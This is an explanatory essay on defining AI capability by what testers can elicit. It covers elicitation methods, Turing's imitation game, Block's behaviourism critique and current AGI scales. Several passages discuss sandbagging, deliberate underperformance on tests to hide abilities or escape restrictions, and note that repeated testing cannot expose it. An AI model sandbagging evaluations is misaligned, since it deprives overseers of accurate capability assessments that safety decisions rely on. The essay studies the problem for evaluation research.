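# Tester-relative definitions of AI capability and the abilities they miss

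## What it means to define a capability by what a tester can bring out

Under a tester-relative definition of AI capability, a system has an ability only if a tester can get it to show that ability. The idea goes back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its typed conversation could pass for a person's. AI companies still use it in the capability levels by which they decide what precautions a new system needs. The definition is practical because nobody can yet inspect a large AI model and list what it can do, so people rely on test results. But those results depend on the testers, and a system may have abilities that its testers never managed to bring out.

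A capability, or ability, is what a system can do. Performance is what it does on a particular occasion and under particular conditions. A student who knows French but sleeps through half the exam has the ability but performs poorly. "Tester" means whoever judges a system's capability, together with the tasks, methods, budget, access and grading they use. A laboratory that tests the same system twice, once with a month to prepare and once with an hour, therefore counts as two testers.

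### How people test a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text to follow it. Its developers train it on a huge number of examples, adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine its output. They do not program its abilities by hand, so someone has to find out after training what it can do.

Tests have much the same parts everywhere, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, defines most of them. A task is a single problem with a defined input and a criterion of success. The model receives the task in a prompt, the text that the tester sends it, which may also include instructions or hints. Each attempt is a trial, and testers run several because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader, which can be a program that checks the answer, a second model with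 a marking scheme, or a person, then marks the attempt. Testers also have to choose what to mark. A model that books flights may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome worth checking is whether the database holds a reservation. In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks the model passes.

Many tests also involve a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator app that improves a system's performance in mathematics. Anthropic points out that such a test measures the model and the scaffold together. The same model may score quite differently in a different scaffold.

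Elicitation means getting a system to show an ability. The quickest methods are to reword the prompt or to put a few solved problems before the new one. A tester with more time can build a better scaffold or allow many attempts at each task. The most invasive method in common use is fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it is reasonable to ask whether the model that passes afterwards is still the one the tester started with.

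### The schema

With this vocabulary the tester-relative definition fits into one sentence:

> System M has capability X for tester T if and only if some method T can try makes M perform at or above a threshold on T's tasks, by T's grading.

Let E be the set of methods available to T, s(e) the score that M reaches on T's tasks when T uses method e, and θ the threshold. Then M has X for T exactly when the largest value of s(e), over all e in E, is at least θ. If two testers share tasks, grading and threshold, but one has extra methods, M has at least as many capabilities for the better-equipped tester, because adding methods to E cannot lower the maximum. M lacks X for T only when every method in E falls short, including those T never tried. So if T could have fine-tuned the model but did not, the failure of T's other methods does not yet show that M lacks X, even by T's own definition.

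Every part of this formula except M depends on the tester. T chooses the tasks that represent X, and textbook exercises may give a different answer from problems that come up at work. T's budget and access determine what E contains. Someone with a chat window can write prompts, and someone with the weights can also fine-tune, but neither can do much without time and money.

Some methods of testing a capability are unfair because they supply the ability being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) give the example of translating single words from French into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is a fair test, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. The paper therefore counts only "reasonable" prompts, and someone has to judge which prompts are reasonable.

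A capability score depends partly on the grader. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a mathematical study of what evaluators can establish, cites evidence that a benchmark score can change when a new judge marks the same responses. The threshold also involves an implicit choice about how to count repeated attempts. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three. A tester who wants a reliable assistant will look at the lower figure, while one who worries about a single successful attack will look at the higher.

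### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, four testers want to know whether a model can find security flaws. Each task is to find the flaw in a short program. The model solves 3% of the tasks with a plain prompt, 40% with worked examples in the prompt, and 85% after fine-tuning on 100 solutions.

| Tester | Methods open to the tester | Best score | Threshold 50% | Threshold 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
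| Journalist with a chat window | Plain prompt | 3% | Cannot | Cannot |
| University group | Plain prompt, worked examples | 40% | Cannot | Can |
| Company with the weights but no solutions to train on | Plain prompt, worked examples | 40% | Cannot | Can |
| Company with the weights and 100 solutions | Plain prompt, worked examples, fine-tuning | 85% | Can | Can |

At a threshold of 50%, only the company with the solutions finds that the model can do the task. Access to the weights is not enough, since the other company has them and still finds, like the university, that the model cannot. The grader could also change the result. Suppose that a quarter of the university group's failures name the right flaw but the wrong line of the program. A grader who accepts those answers adds 15 percentage points, which brings the group to 55% and changes its finding from "cannot" to "can", even though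 the model's answers are the same.

The journalist's row shows a weakness in the schema. The journalist could type worked examples into the chat window but does not know that they help, and the schema does not specify whether such a method counts as one the journalist "can try". Because the schema defines what a system can do by what a tester can do, the definition remains unclear until someone specifies how much know-how to assume.

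The verdicts in the table don't contradict each other as long as each keeps its qualifier, "for the journalist" or "for the company". Published claims tend to omit such qualifiers. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) collected 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models, and they estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about particular models. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on such models, and 2.2% of the abstracts, disclose whether the mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation settings is really a claim about one testing configuration.

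### Evidence for a capability, or what a capability is

People use the schema in two ways and often switch between them. On the evidence reading, whether M has X is a fact about M, and T's result is evidence whose quality depends on how T ran the test. On the definitional reading, having X just means passing T's test, so the result isn't evidence of any further fact.

The definitional reading descends from operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing beyond the operations by which people measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed it in 1927, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces it partly to a problem in his laboratory. He had created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, all the known gauges broke down, and it was no longer clear what a statement about such a pressure meant. He also accepted the awkward consequence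 that, strictly speaking, different operations define different concepts, so length measured by ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are two concepts with the same name. By the same reasoning, the invented model has three abilities to find security flaws, one for each method of elicitation.

Recent engineering papers come close to this. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which profiles models for particular applications, says that for a testbed the word capability "must be operational", and treats the level of evidence as part of the capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test samples, and uses the groups where the model does poorly to decide what training data to add. The definitional reading does little harm for purposes like these. A firm that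 wants to know whether a model will pick the right tool in the firm's own software doesn't need to know what the model might do elsewhere.

As a general account of capability, this definition faces an old objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Donald Gillies among others. If the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and nobody can ever run a bad test. Engineers plainly believe that tests can be bad. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks for AI agents, found that a task might ask for a script without giving a file path while the grader required a particular one, so an agent could fail because of a requirement missing from its instructions. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores 0% over many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task. That advice makes sense only if a model can have an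 ability that its score doesn't reflect. A defender of the definition may answer that the repaired test is just a new tester with a new result. Perhaps so, but then it is hard to see why anyone should prefer the repaired test to the broken one.

Greenblatt and colleagues take a position in between. In their terms, a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task, and possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, whether or not anyone has found that prompt. A capability is hidden from a party, such as an auditor, when such a prompt exists but the party does not know it. The auditor's ignorance therefore does not change what the model possesses. Possession is still relative to prompting, though. They note that their definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that users with access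 to the weights could exploit.

The choice of reading matters most when a low score is used to argue that a system is safe. Developers make that argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Suppose the developer of the invented model tests it with prompts alone, gets 40%, and reports that it cannot find security flaws. On the definitional reading, the report is true for those testers and leaves no further question. But the harm depends on who gets the model next. If the developer publishes the weights, an outsider with 100 solutions reaches 85%. With tasks, grading and threshold held equal, failure for one tester guarantees failure for another only if the first has every method that the second has. On the evidence reading, the 40% is some reason to think the model lacks the ability, but the less the testers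 tried, the weaker that reason is.

Mahran writes that, on the usual account of missed abilities, a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking", but argues that effort is not enough. A model can answer as a weaker model would, so a safety case that rests on test behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperates.

### Three kinds of hidden ability

An *unelicited ability* is one that the unchanged system would show under a method the tester did not try. At a threshold of 30%, the invented model has an unelicited ability relative to the journalist, because worked examples in the prompt, which the journalist did not try, would bring it out.

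A *latent ability* is one that a system shows only after someone makes a small change to the system itself, such as brief further training. The invented model's 85% may reflect a latent ability if fine-tuning on 100 solutions counts as a small change and did not simply teach the model the skill.

A *withheld ability* is one that the model or its developer suppresses on purpose. A model does this by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes models that hide a dangerous capability in order to escape restrictions from models that hold back effort on safety work such as security review. Developers suppress abilities through safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests.

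The kinds can overlap, because "withheld" describes why an ability does not appear in a test, while "unelicited" and "latent" describe what it would take to bring it out. If a cleverly worded prompt gets past a refusal, the ability was withheld, and it was also unelicited for every tester who had not tried that prompt.

The definitional reading also has the most trouble with withheld abilities. Bengio and colleagues define sandbagging as performing below a system's capabilities on evaluations. But if a capability is whatever T can bring out, a model that completely hides an ability from T is not sandbagging, because relative to T it has no such capability to fall short of. The term applies again if a better-equipped tester can bring out the ability, but the same problem recurs with any model that can hide the ability from that tester too.

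## From the Turing test to dispositions and capacities

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. He argued that if the meaning of "think" lay in ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, an idea he thought absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who questions both by teleprinter to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. On the usual reading, the machine's task is to pass for a human being, whether man or woman.

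The game has most of the parts of a tester-relative definition. The interrogator chooses and grades the tasks, and the threshold is how often the interrogator guesses wrong when a man and a woman play. Turing left much of the rest open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the weight of a result depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human player are, and how many sessions they hold. Many long wins against experts are strong evidence of intelligence, unlike one short win against novices.

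But Turing did not claim that a machine thinks *only if* it wins the game. Later readers added that condition, which is what makes a tester-relative definition miss hidden abilities. Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Likewise, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does win. In an introduction to Turing's paper, Jack Copeland concludes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as anyone who breathes unaided is alive, though a patient who cannot may be alive too. In a 1952 radio discussion quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, Turing said that if he had to define thinking he could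 add little except that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

### Mistakes on purpose

Turing even described a machine that hides an ability in order to satisfy its judge. According to one criticism, an interrogator could identify any machine by giving it a few sums, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing does not comment on the error, so it may be a deliberate mistake by the player, or a slip by Turing or the printer.

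Making a convincing mistake takes more skill than giving the right answer. To miss a sum by exactly 100, a machine almost has to work out the right answer first, and it also needs some grasp of the errors people make. Turing recognized this second requirement when he wrote that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable choice of mistake. The wrong sum helps the machine imitate a person, but someone who read the same transcript to find out how well it adds would underrate it. Turing had described a machine performing below its ability to influence a tester's verdict, decades before anyone ran sandbagging experiments on language models.

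### Intelligence as passing the test

Readers who wanted a definition could take one from behaviourism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes it as a movement in psychology and philosophy that emphasised outward behaviour and dismissed inner experience, and sometimes inner processes as well. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block looked for the best definition of intelligence that a behaviourist could draw from Turing's game. He revised the definition each time it failed, then tried to refute the final version. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

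The first version is operationalist and defines an intelligent system as one that passes the Turing test if someone administers it. Block adds a variant in the style of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: if a system takes the test, it is intelligent if and only if it passes. The two versions differ on systems that nobody tests. Let T stand for "takes the test", P for "passes" and I for "is intelligent". The first version equates I with T → P. If the arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, T → P is true whenever T is false, so every untested stone would be intelligent. Carnap's form, T → (I ↔ P), avoids this result but leaves open whether untested systems are intelligent.

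Both versions share a fault that critics found in Bridgman's operationalism, which is that they don't allow for a test being faulty. If a loose wire in the teleprinter made a thinking machine fail the test, both versions would imply that the machine could not think.

### Intelligence as a disposition to pass

The obvious fix is to define intelligence as a *disposition* to pass the Turing test. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a glass is brittle even if nobody has dropped it. Under this definition, a single result no longer shows whether a machine is intelligent, because a loose wire could make an intelligent machine fail and luck could let an unintelligent one pass.

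The tendency is still a tendency to satisfy a human judge, and judges err in both directions. A harsh judge may fail an intelligent machine because its style reveals that it is a machine. Asking the judge instead whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person does not help. The definition of intelligence would then be circular, because it would rely on a judgement about intelligence, and a judge prejudiced against machine-like thinking would still fail the machine.

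Block thought gullible judges were a more serious problem. His example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitates a psychiatrist. It looks for key words and responds to the highest-ranked one, so "My father is afraid of everybody" draws a stock reply about fathers because "father" ranks above "everybody". It swaps "you" for "I" to turn a remark into a question, and when it finds no key word, it may go back to an earlier sentence that contained "my". A version of the program takes only about two hundred lines of code, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. People who set out to probe the program usually see through it quickly, but Block expects that a more complex and equally mindless one could fool almost any judge. How easily a program fools people depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and it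 would be silly to let the nature of thought depend on that.

Block therefore reformulates the definition without a judge, so that conversational intelligence is the disposition to produce "a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any verbal stimuli, "whatever they may be". These stimuli include questions that no interrogator has thought of, so the definition no longer relies on anyone's skill at asking. It doesn't rely on a tester's grading either, provided that someone can define, without circularity, what makes a series of replies "sensible". Block doubts that anyone can, but grants it to the behaviourist as an enormous concession.

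### Abilities without the disposition

Hidden abilities are a problem even for definitions that don't mention a judge. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. It is a lawlike fact about them that they don't wince or cry out, not a temporary feat of self-control. If such people are possible, being in pain does not require a disposition to behave as if in pain. Paralysis is a more familiar case, since a paralysed person may be thinking clearly but have no disposition to say or do anything that would show it.

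Block applies the point to intelligence by describing a machine whose program makes it believe that acting intelligently is not in its interest. The machine could answer the interrogator well but doesn't. Because it has no disposition to respond sensibly, it is unintelligent under the definition, yet a machine that holds a view about its own interests and acts on it would seem to have some intelligence.

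Block credits Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach with an older argument that explains why such cases are so easy to construct. How people tend to behave depends on several of their mental states at once. Someone who wants an ice cream will take one they are offered only if they recognise it as ice cream, don't suspect that it is axle grease offered as a joke, and have no stronger wish, such as not to owe a favour. The same desire can therefore lead to different behaviour in different people, and nobody can say what behaviour it leads to without mentioning their other mental states.

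If some argument would change the reluctant machine's belief, a tester who typed that argument would bring out the ability without altering the program. The machine would still wrongly fail the disposition definition, which requires sensible replies to every sequence of remarks, because it replies badly to any sequence that lacks the argument. But the program may keep the belief fixed whatever anyone types, in which case only someone who can alter the machine's internal state will see the ability.

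### Intelligence as a capacity

Block's last repair is to replace "disposition" with "capacity" in the definition. He calls the result the neo-Turing Test conception of intelligence. The perfect actor, the paralysed person and the reluctant machine all have the capacity to respond sensibly, though they do not or cannot exercise it.

The new word rescues them because it brings in something that "disposition" left out. To a first approximation, a disposition amounts to a list of conditionals that run from inputs to outputs:

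> If input i₁ occurs, the system emits output o₁; if i₂ occurs, it emits o₂; and so on.

The conditionals for a capacity also mention internal states:

> If the system is in state s₁ and input i₁ occurs, it emits o₁; if it is in s₂ and i₂ occurs, it emits o₂; and so on.

Suppose someone asks the reluctant machine for 12 times 12. The conditional "if someone asks, it answers 144" is false. It becomes true if we add an internal state, as in "if it believed that good answers served its interest, and someone asked, it would answer 144". For the paralysed person, the relevant state may be having no curare, a paralysing poison, in the blood. For a simple machine, it may be having an intact fuse. Philosophers still dispute whether conditionals of this kind can define an ability.

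If the list of states includes beliefs and desires, the definition explains one mental term with the help of others, which behaviourists wanted to avoid. Block allows them to describe the states in physiological or functional terms instead. But a description of nerves or circuits is not a description of behaviour either, and Block expects some readers to object that no genuine behaviourist could accept it. "So much the better," he replies, since he means to show that behaviourism fails even with this concession.

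Then someone has to decide which internal states to allow. Nobody who credits a system with a capacity has an endless list of conditionals in mind, so the definition will always be somewhat vague. But it can't let everything about the system vary, or Jimmy Carter would have the capacity to bear children, because in some possible world surgeons have given him a womb. Block comments that the capacities someone has differ from those he might have had, but he gives no rule for telling them apart. The same difficulty arises when a tester changes a language model's weights. Removing a tendency to hold back answers looks like clearing curare from the blood, while training the model in a subject missing from its earlier training looks more like the surgery. Many changes will fall between these, and the meaning of "capacity" doesn't settle whether they reveal a capacity the model already had or give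 it a new one.

The capacity definition correctly classifies hidden abilities, but when a system fails, conversation alone may not be enough to apply it. An interrogator at a teleprinter can vary the questions, but sees the machine only in the states it happens to be in. To find out what the reluctant machine would say if it held a different belief, someone has to change the belief or understand the mechanism well enough to predict the result.

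### The lookup-table machine

So far the trouble has been with abilities that do not show. Block noticed that the opposite case, a perfect pretence of intelligence, is harder to imagine. Someone who feels no pain can act it perfectly, but any system that was so good at pretending to be intelligent would, it seems, have to be intelligent. The capacity to respond sensibly might therefore still guarantee intelligence. To show that it does not, Block described a machine much like one that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched in 1956. The argument has six steps:

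1. English has a finite number of words, so there are only finitely many conversations that a typist could type in an hour.
2. In some of these, at least one party's contributions are sensible throughout. A very large and clever team could in principle list them all, perhaps by deciding at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on.
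4. The machine responds sensibly to whatever the interrogator types for an hour, so it has the capacity.
5. The machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence on show belongs to the programmers.
6. The capacity to respond sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. Block supports it with the story of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of Jones's intelligence. Block also answers the possible objection that every machine owes its cleverness to its makers. He argues that a machine built with general means of learning and solving problems would show intelligence of its own, whereas any pun from the table machine is one that a programmer thought of and put in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is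 less certain that the table machine lacks intelligence, because it processes information, however inefficiently, and that together with its behaviour might be enough for some level of intelligence.

Block concludes from the sixth step that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. He allows that Martians with inner mechanisms quite different from people's could also be intelligent, provided that those mechanisms are not like the table's.

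The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block estimates that it would hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per hour. That is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim. This seems right for definitions, but Copeland argues that it doesn't affect Turing's position, since Turing needed to claim only that whatever plays the game well in the actual world thinks.

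### Replies from behaviour and from size

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), accepts that the table machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He argues that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. Anyone who agrees has to find a fault in replies that are stipulated to be sensible. One possible fault is that the machine could not carry on after the hour is up, whereas a person could. Block had already answered that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years and none for five hundred, and that the programmers could in principle make the table long enough to match. Another possible fault is that the machine doesn't know recent news, but an intelligent castaway wouldn't either. It is hard to see what fault would remain if the machine's behaviour matched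 a person's for a lifetime.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that the table machine is logically possible and works out what a judge could learn in a universe like this one. His model is the interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering random challenges. Suppose the prover claims that two large networks differ in structure. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles the labels on its points, and asks which it is. If the structures differ, a prover who can compare them is right every time. If the structures are the same, the prover can only guess, and survives k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a thousand after ten rounds. The verifier never gets a deductive proof, but can make the risk of error as small as necessary by running more rounds.

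Shieber applies the same reasoning to the phrase "whatever they may be". A system counts as having a general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws k sequences at random and requires sensible responses to three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the general capacity passes by luck is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A monkey typing at random is therefore very unlikely to pass. The calculation assumes that the judge samples uniformly and independently, which no real interrogator does. Shieber notes, however, that a judge who adapts each test to earlier answers could in theory do better.

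A machine with a complete table would pass any such sample, so Shieber argues from the table's size. Answers to one fixed set of questions take little room to store, but to answer even half of all possible questions from memory, a machine needs a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are in effect about 2ⁿ different passages of n characters. At 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of talk, that number passes 10²⁰⁰, Shieber's generous upper limit on the bits that the universe could store. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of some 800 words, or about four minutes, would need a larger table. A machine that keeps passing unrestricted tests of that length cannot be reading its replies from a table.

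Block had considered adding a ban on exponential growth to the definition, but objected that this would be a condition on internal processing and would therefore concede psychologism. Shieber answers that a judge can check the condition from outside, given a very weak assumption about physics. That seems a good reply to the table machine, but to little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that other ways of merely simulating intelligence may be physically possible even if the table is not. Block himself suggested combining a smaller table with a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's. This machine would have to do only as well as most people, who would get bored in a long test and lose track of the conversation.

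### Why the replies do not reach hidden abilities

Ben-Yami and Shieber both address systems that seem intelligent but are not. Their replies help little with the opposite case, a system whose intelligence is not apparent. Shieber defends passing the test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence, and calls the arguments against treating it as a necessary condition simple, clear and uncontroversial.

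The sampling argument cannot show whether a machine lacks a capacity, because sampling questions varies the inputs in Block's conditionals but not the internal state. If the reluctant machine answers 1,000 random questions badly, the judge can be practically certain that it would answer most other questions badly too. The judge can therefore draw a sound conclusion about the machine's disposition, but cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling to answer well, even after another thousand questions of the same sort. Shieber also considers the risk of failing a capable system, and shows that this risk too shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. However, the proof assumes that a capable system responds sensibly to most of what the judge might say, for instance 90% of it, and the reluctant machine doesn't.

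Success is better evidence than failure, because a machine that keeps giving good answers has shown that it can give them. Yet a high overall score can also conceal an ability. Suppose a machine answers every question well except those about picking locks, which make up 1% of all possible questions. It would easily pass Shieber's test. But a judge who asked only about locks would get only bad answers, and again couldn't tell whether the machine didn't know how to pick locks or was unwilling to say.

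Hidden abilities are an even harder problem for Ben-Yami's position. Two machines might give identical replies even though one cannot answer a question and the other can answer it but never will. If only linguistic behaviour counts, the two must be judged the same. A behaviourist can distinguish them by considering what each would say if its beliefs or wiring were different, but this brings back the capacity definition, which refers to internal states. Psychologism allows the two machines to differ, which gives a tester a reason to look inside them, but it offers little guidance on what to look for. Block says that the table machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and admits that he wishes he could say more about what that richness is.

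## How present-day capability scales depend on the tester

The scales that researchers now use to rank AI systems mostly follow Turing rather than Block, because they grade what a system does and leave out the processing behind it. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) set out to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. They review nine earlier definitions, starting with the Turing test. They reject the test because language models already pass some versions and because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. But they agree with Turing that what a machine can do is a separate question from whether it thinks, and they consider the question of what it can do easier to answer and more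 important for judging its effects.

### Potential and demonstration

Morris and colleagues propose six principles for any definition of AGI. One is to focus on "capabilities, not processes", so a system need not be conscious or think as people do. If anyone could build Block's lookup table, its level would depend only on its answers. Another is to focus on "potential, not deployment", so a system need only be capable of replacing a certain amount of human labour. If it had to replace that labour in practice, its status would depend on laws and public opinion.

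"Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English would use only literate, fluent people. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and a Virtuoso one the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level can apply to one narrow task or to a wide range of them. The chess computer Deep Blue was a narrow Virtuoso. ChatGPT in September 2023 was Competent at short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging as a general system. The scale improves on Turing's game in one respect, because a machine that never gets a sum wrong gets credit for it and doesn't need to fake mistakes.

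A system earns a level by demonstrating the required tasks at the required standard. Like Turing, Morris and colleagues offer this as a sufficient condition, and the word "potential" suggests that a system could have a level it has never demonstrated. But anyone who uses the scale also has to place the systems that fail. According to the paper's section on testing, a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system "cannot adequately perform". The tester observes only that the system *did not* perform them, however, and the section does not explain when such a failure shows that the system cannot. It also gives no guidance on prompts, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. It discusses tools, but only as help for the people in the comparison. A self-driving car, for example, is better compared with drivers who have modern safety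 aids than with drivers who have none.

The same section has a good answer to hidden failures. Testers should keep adding tasks, and if a system passes most of them, including the new ones, any failures they have missed are probably too unusual to matter in practice. It is hard to see how a similar argument could work for hidden abilities, because one untried prompt might bring out competence in a whole subject, possibly a dangerous one. Morris and colleagues lean towards including dangerous abilities in the tests, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, and an ability of that kind matters even if testers have overlooked it.

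The paper does discuss prompting elsewhere, when it rates OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. Morris and colleagues rate it an Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, even though it sometimes gives hands the wrong number of fingers. But they say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users cannot write prompts that bring out its best work. Skilled prompt writers even sell their prompts online. In the schema's terms, the same system has a different level for each of these two testers.

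Morris and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should approximate deployed rather than idealised performance. That makes sense for someone who wants to know what the public will get out of a product, but it fits badly with their principle of "potential, not deployment". A benchmark that used the average customer's prompts would rate DALL-E 2 as Competent and miss the potential the principle was meant to recognise.

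### Profiles of whole systems

The levels did not specify which abilities to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which is also from DeepMind and shares three authors with the earlier paper, addresses this by listing ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

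Their protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system private, independently checked tasks for each faculty, in several formats.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples and tools.
3. For each faculty, testers calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms. The ten results form its "cognitive profile".

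DeepMind's 2023 levels and its other scale use different comparison groups, so the same system could be above the median on one and below it on the other. For example, a system that outperforms half of all adults with a secondary education at a specialist task may still be far below the median specialist.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the bare model. Companies often don't disclose how a system works, its parts may be hard to separate, and results for the model alone would not represent what users get. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the harness, or scaffold, around it, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system is allowed to search the internet during a test of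 historical knowledge, the result reflects its searching rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues leave such cases to the designers of each test, but ask that the human participants at least get the same tools.

They also want every estimate to come with a measure of its uncertainty, and they name three main sources of uncertainty: poor tasks, such as those with bad prompts; tests that fail to isolate the faculty they are meant to measure; and variation in a system's answers from one run to the next. They don't list deliberate underperformance, although they say the list is incomplete.

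The omission matters because more tests of the same kind would not expose sandbagging, just as they would not help with Block's reluctant machine. Suppose a system could pass 90% of the tasks but deliberately passes only 50%. After 100 independent tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 40% to 60%. After 10,000, it would run from about 49% to 51%, which is more precise but no closer to 90%.

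Burnell and colleagues separate abilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do, and leave propensities largely to other work. But a propensity to hold back on tests, known as sandbagging, lowers the ability scores themselves. Their list of abilities covers much of what sandbagging requires, including deception, which they define partly as hiding one's intentions, and inhibitory control, the ability to suppress a habitual response. If a system scored high on deception, that would be a reason to distrust its low scores on other abilities. A low deception score would be less informative, since a good deceiver could produce one.

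### A score that anyone can award

The tester's role is easy to see in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scale adapts a standard theory of human intelligence and the tests psychologists use with it. The scale gives equal weight to ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and a score of 100% means AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage.

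The scale is a list of tasks with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone may assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so the definition doesn't go out of date with a particular dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different scores, and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. A system's score therefore depends on who grades it and when.

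Scores also depend on the settings the tester chooses. The published profile of GPT-5 used "Auto" mode. In "thinking" mode, GPT-5 often took a long time to answer, which would lower its score for speed.

Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter about tools than the DeepMind team. They turn off search for questions of common sense, though they allow it for current affairs. They use the term "capability contortion" for a system using a strength to make up for a weakness, such as looking up facts that the model cannot reliably recall, or feeding it huge amounts of text at once because it cannot store new memories. They worry that such workarounds create an illusion of general ability. Restricting search suits their purpose of finding weaknesses in the underlying abilities, but a tester who turns it off will also miss things that the system can do for a customer who leaves it on.

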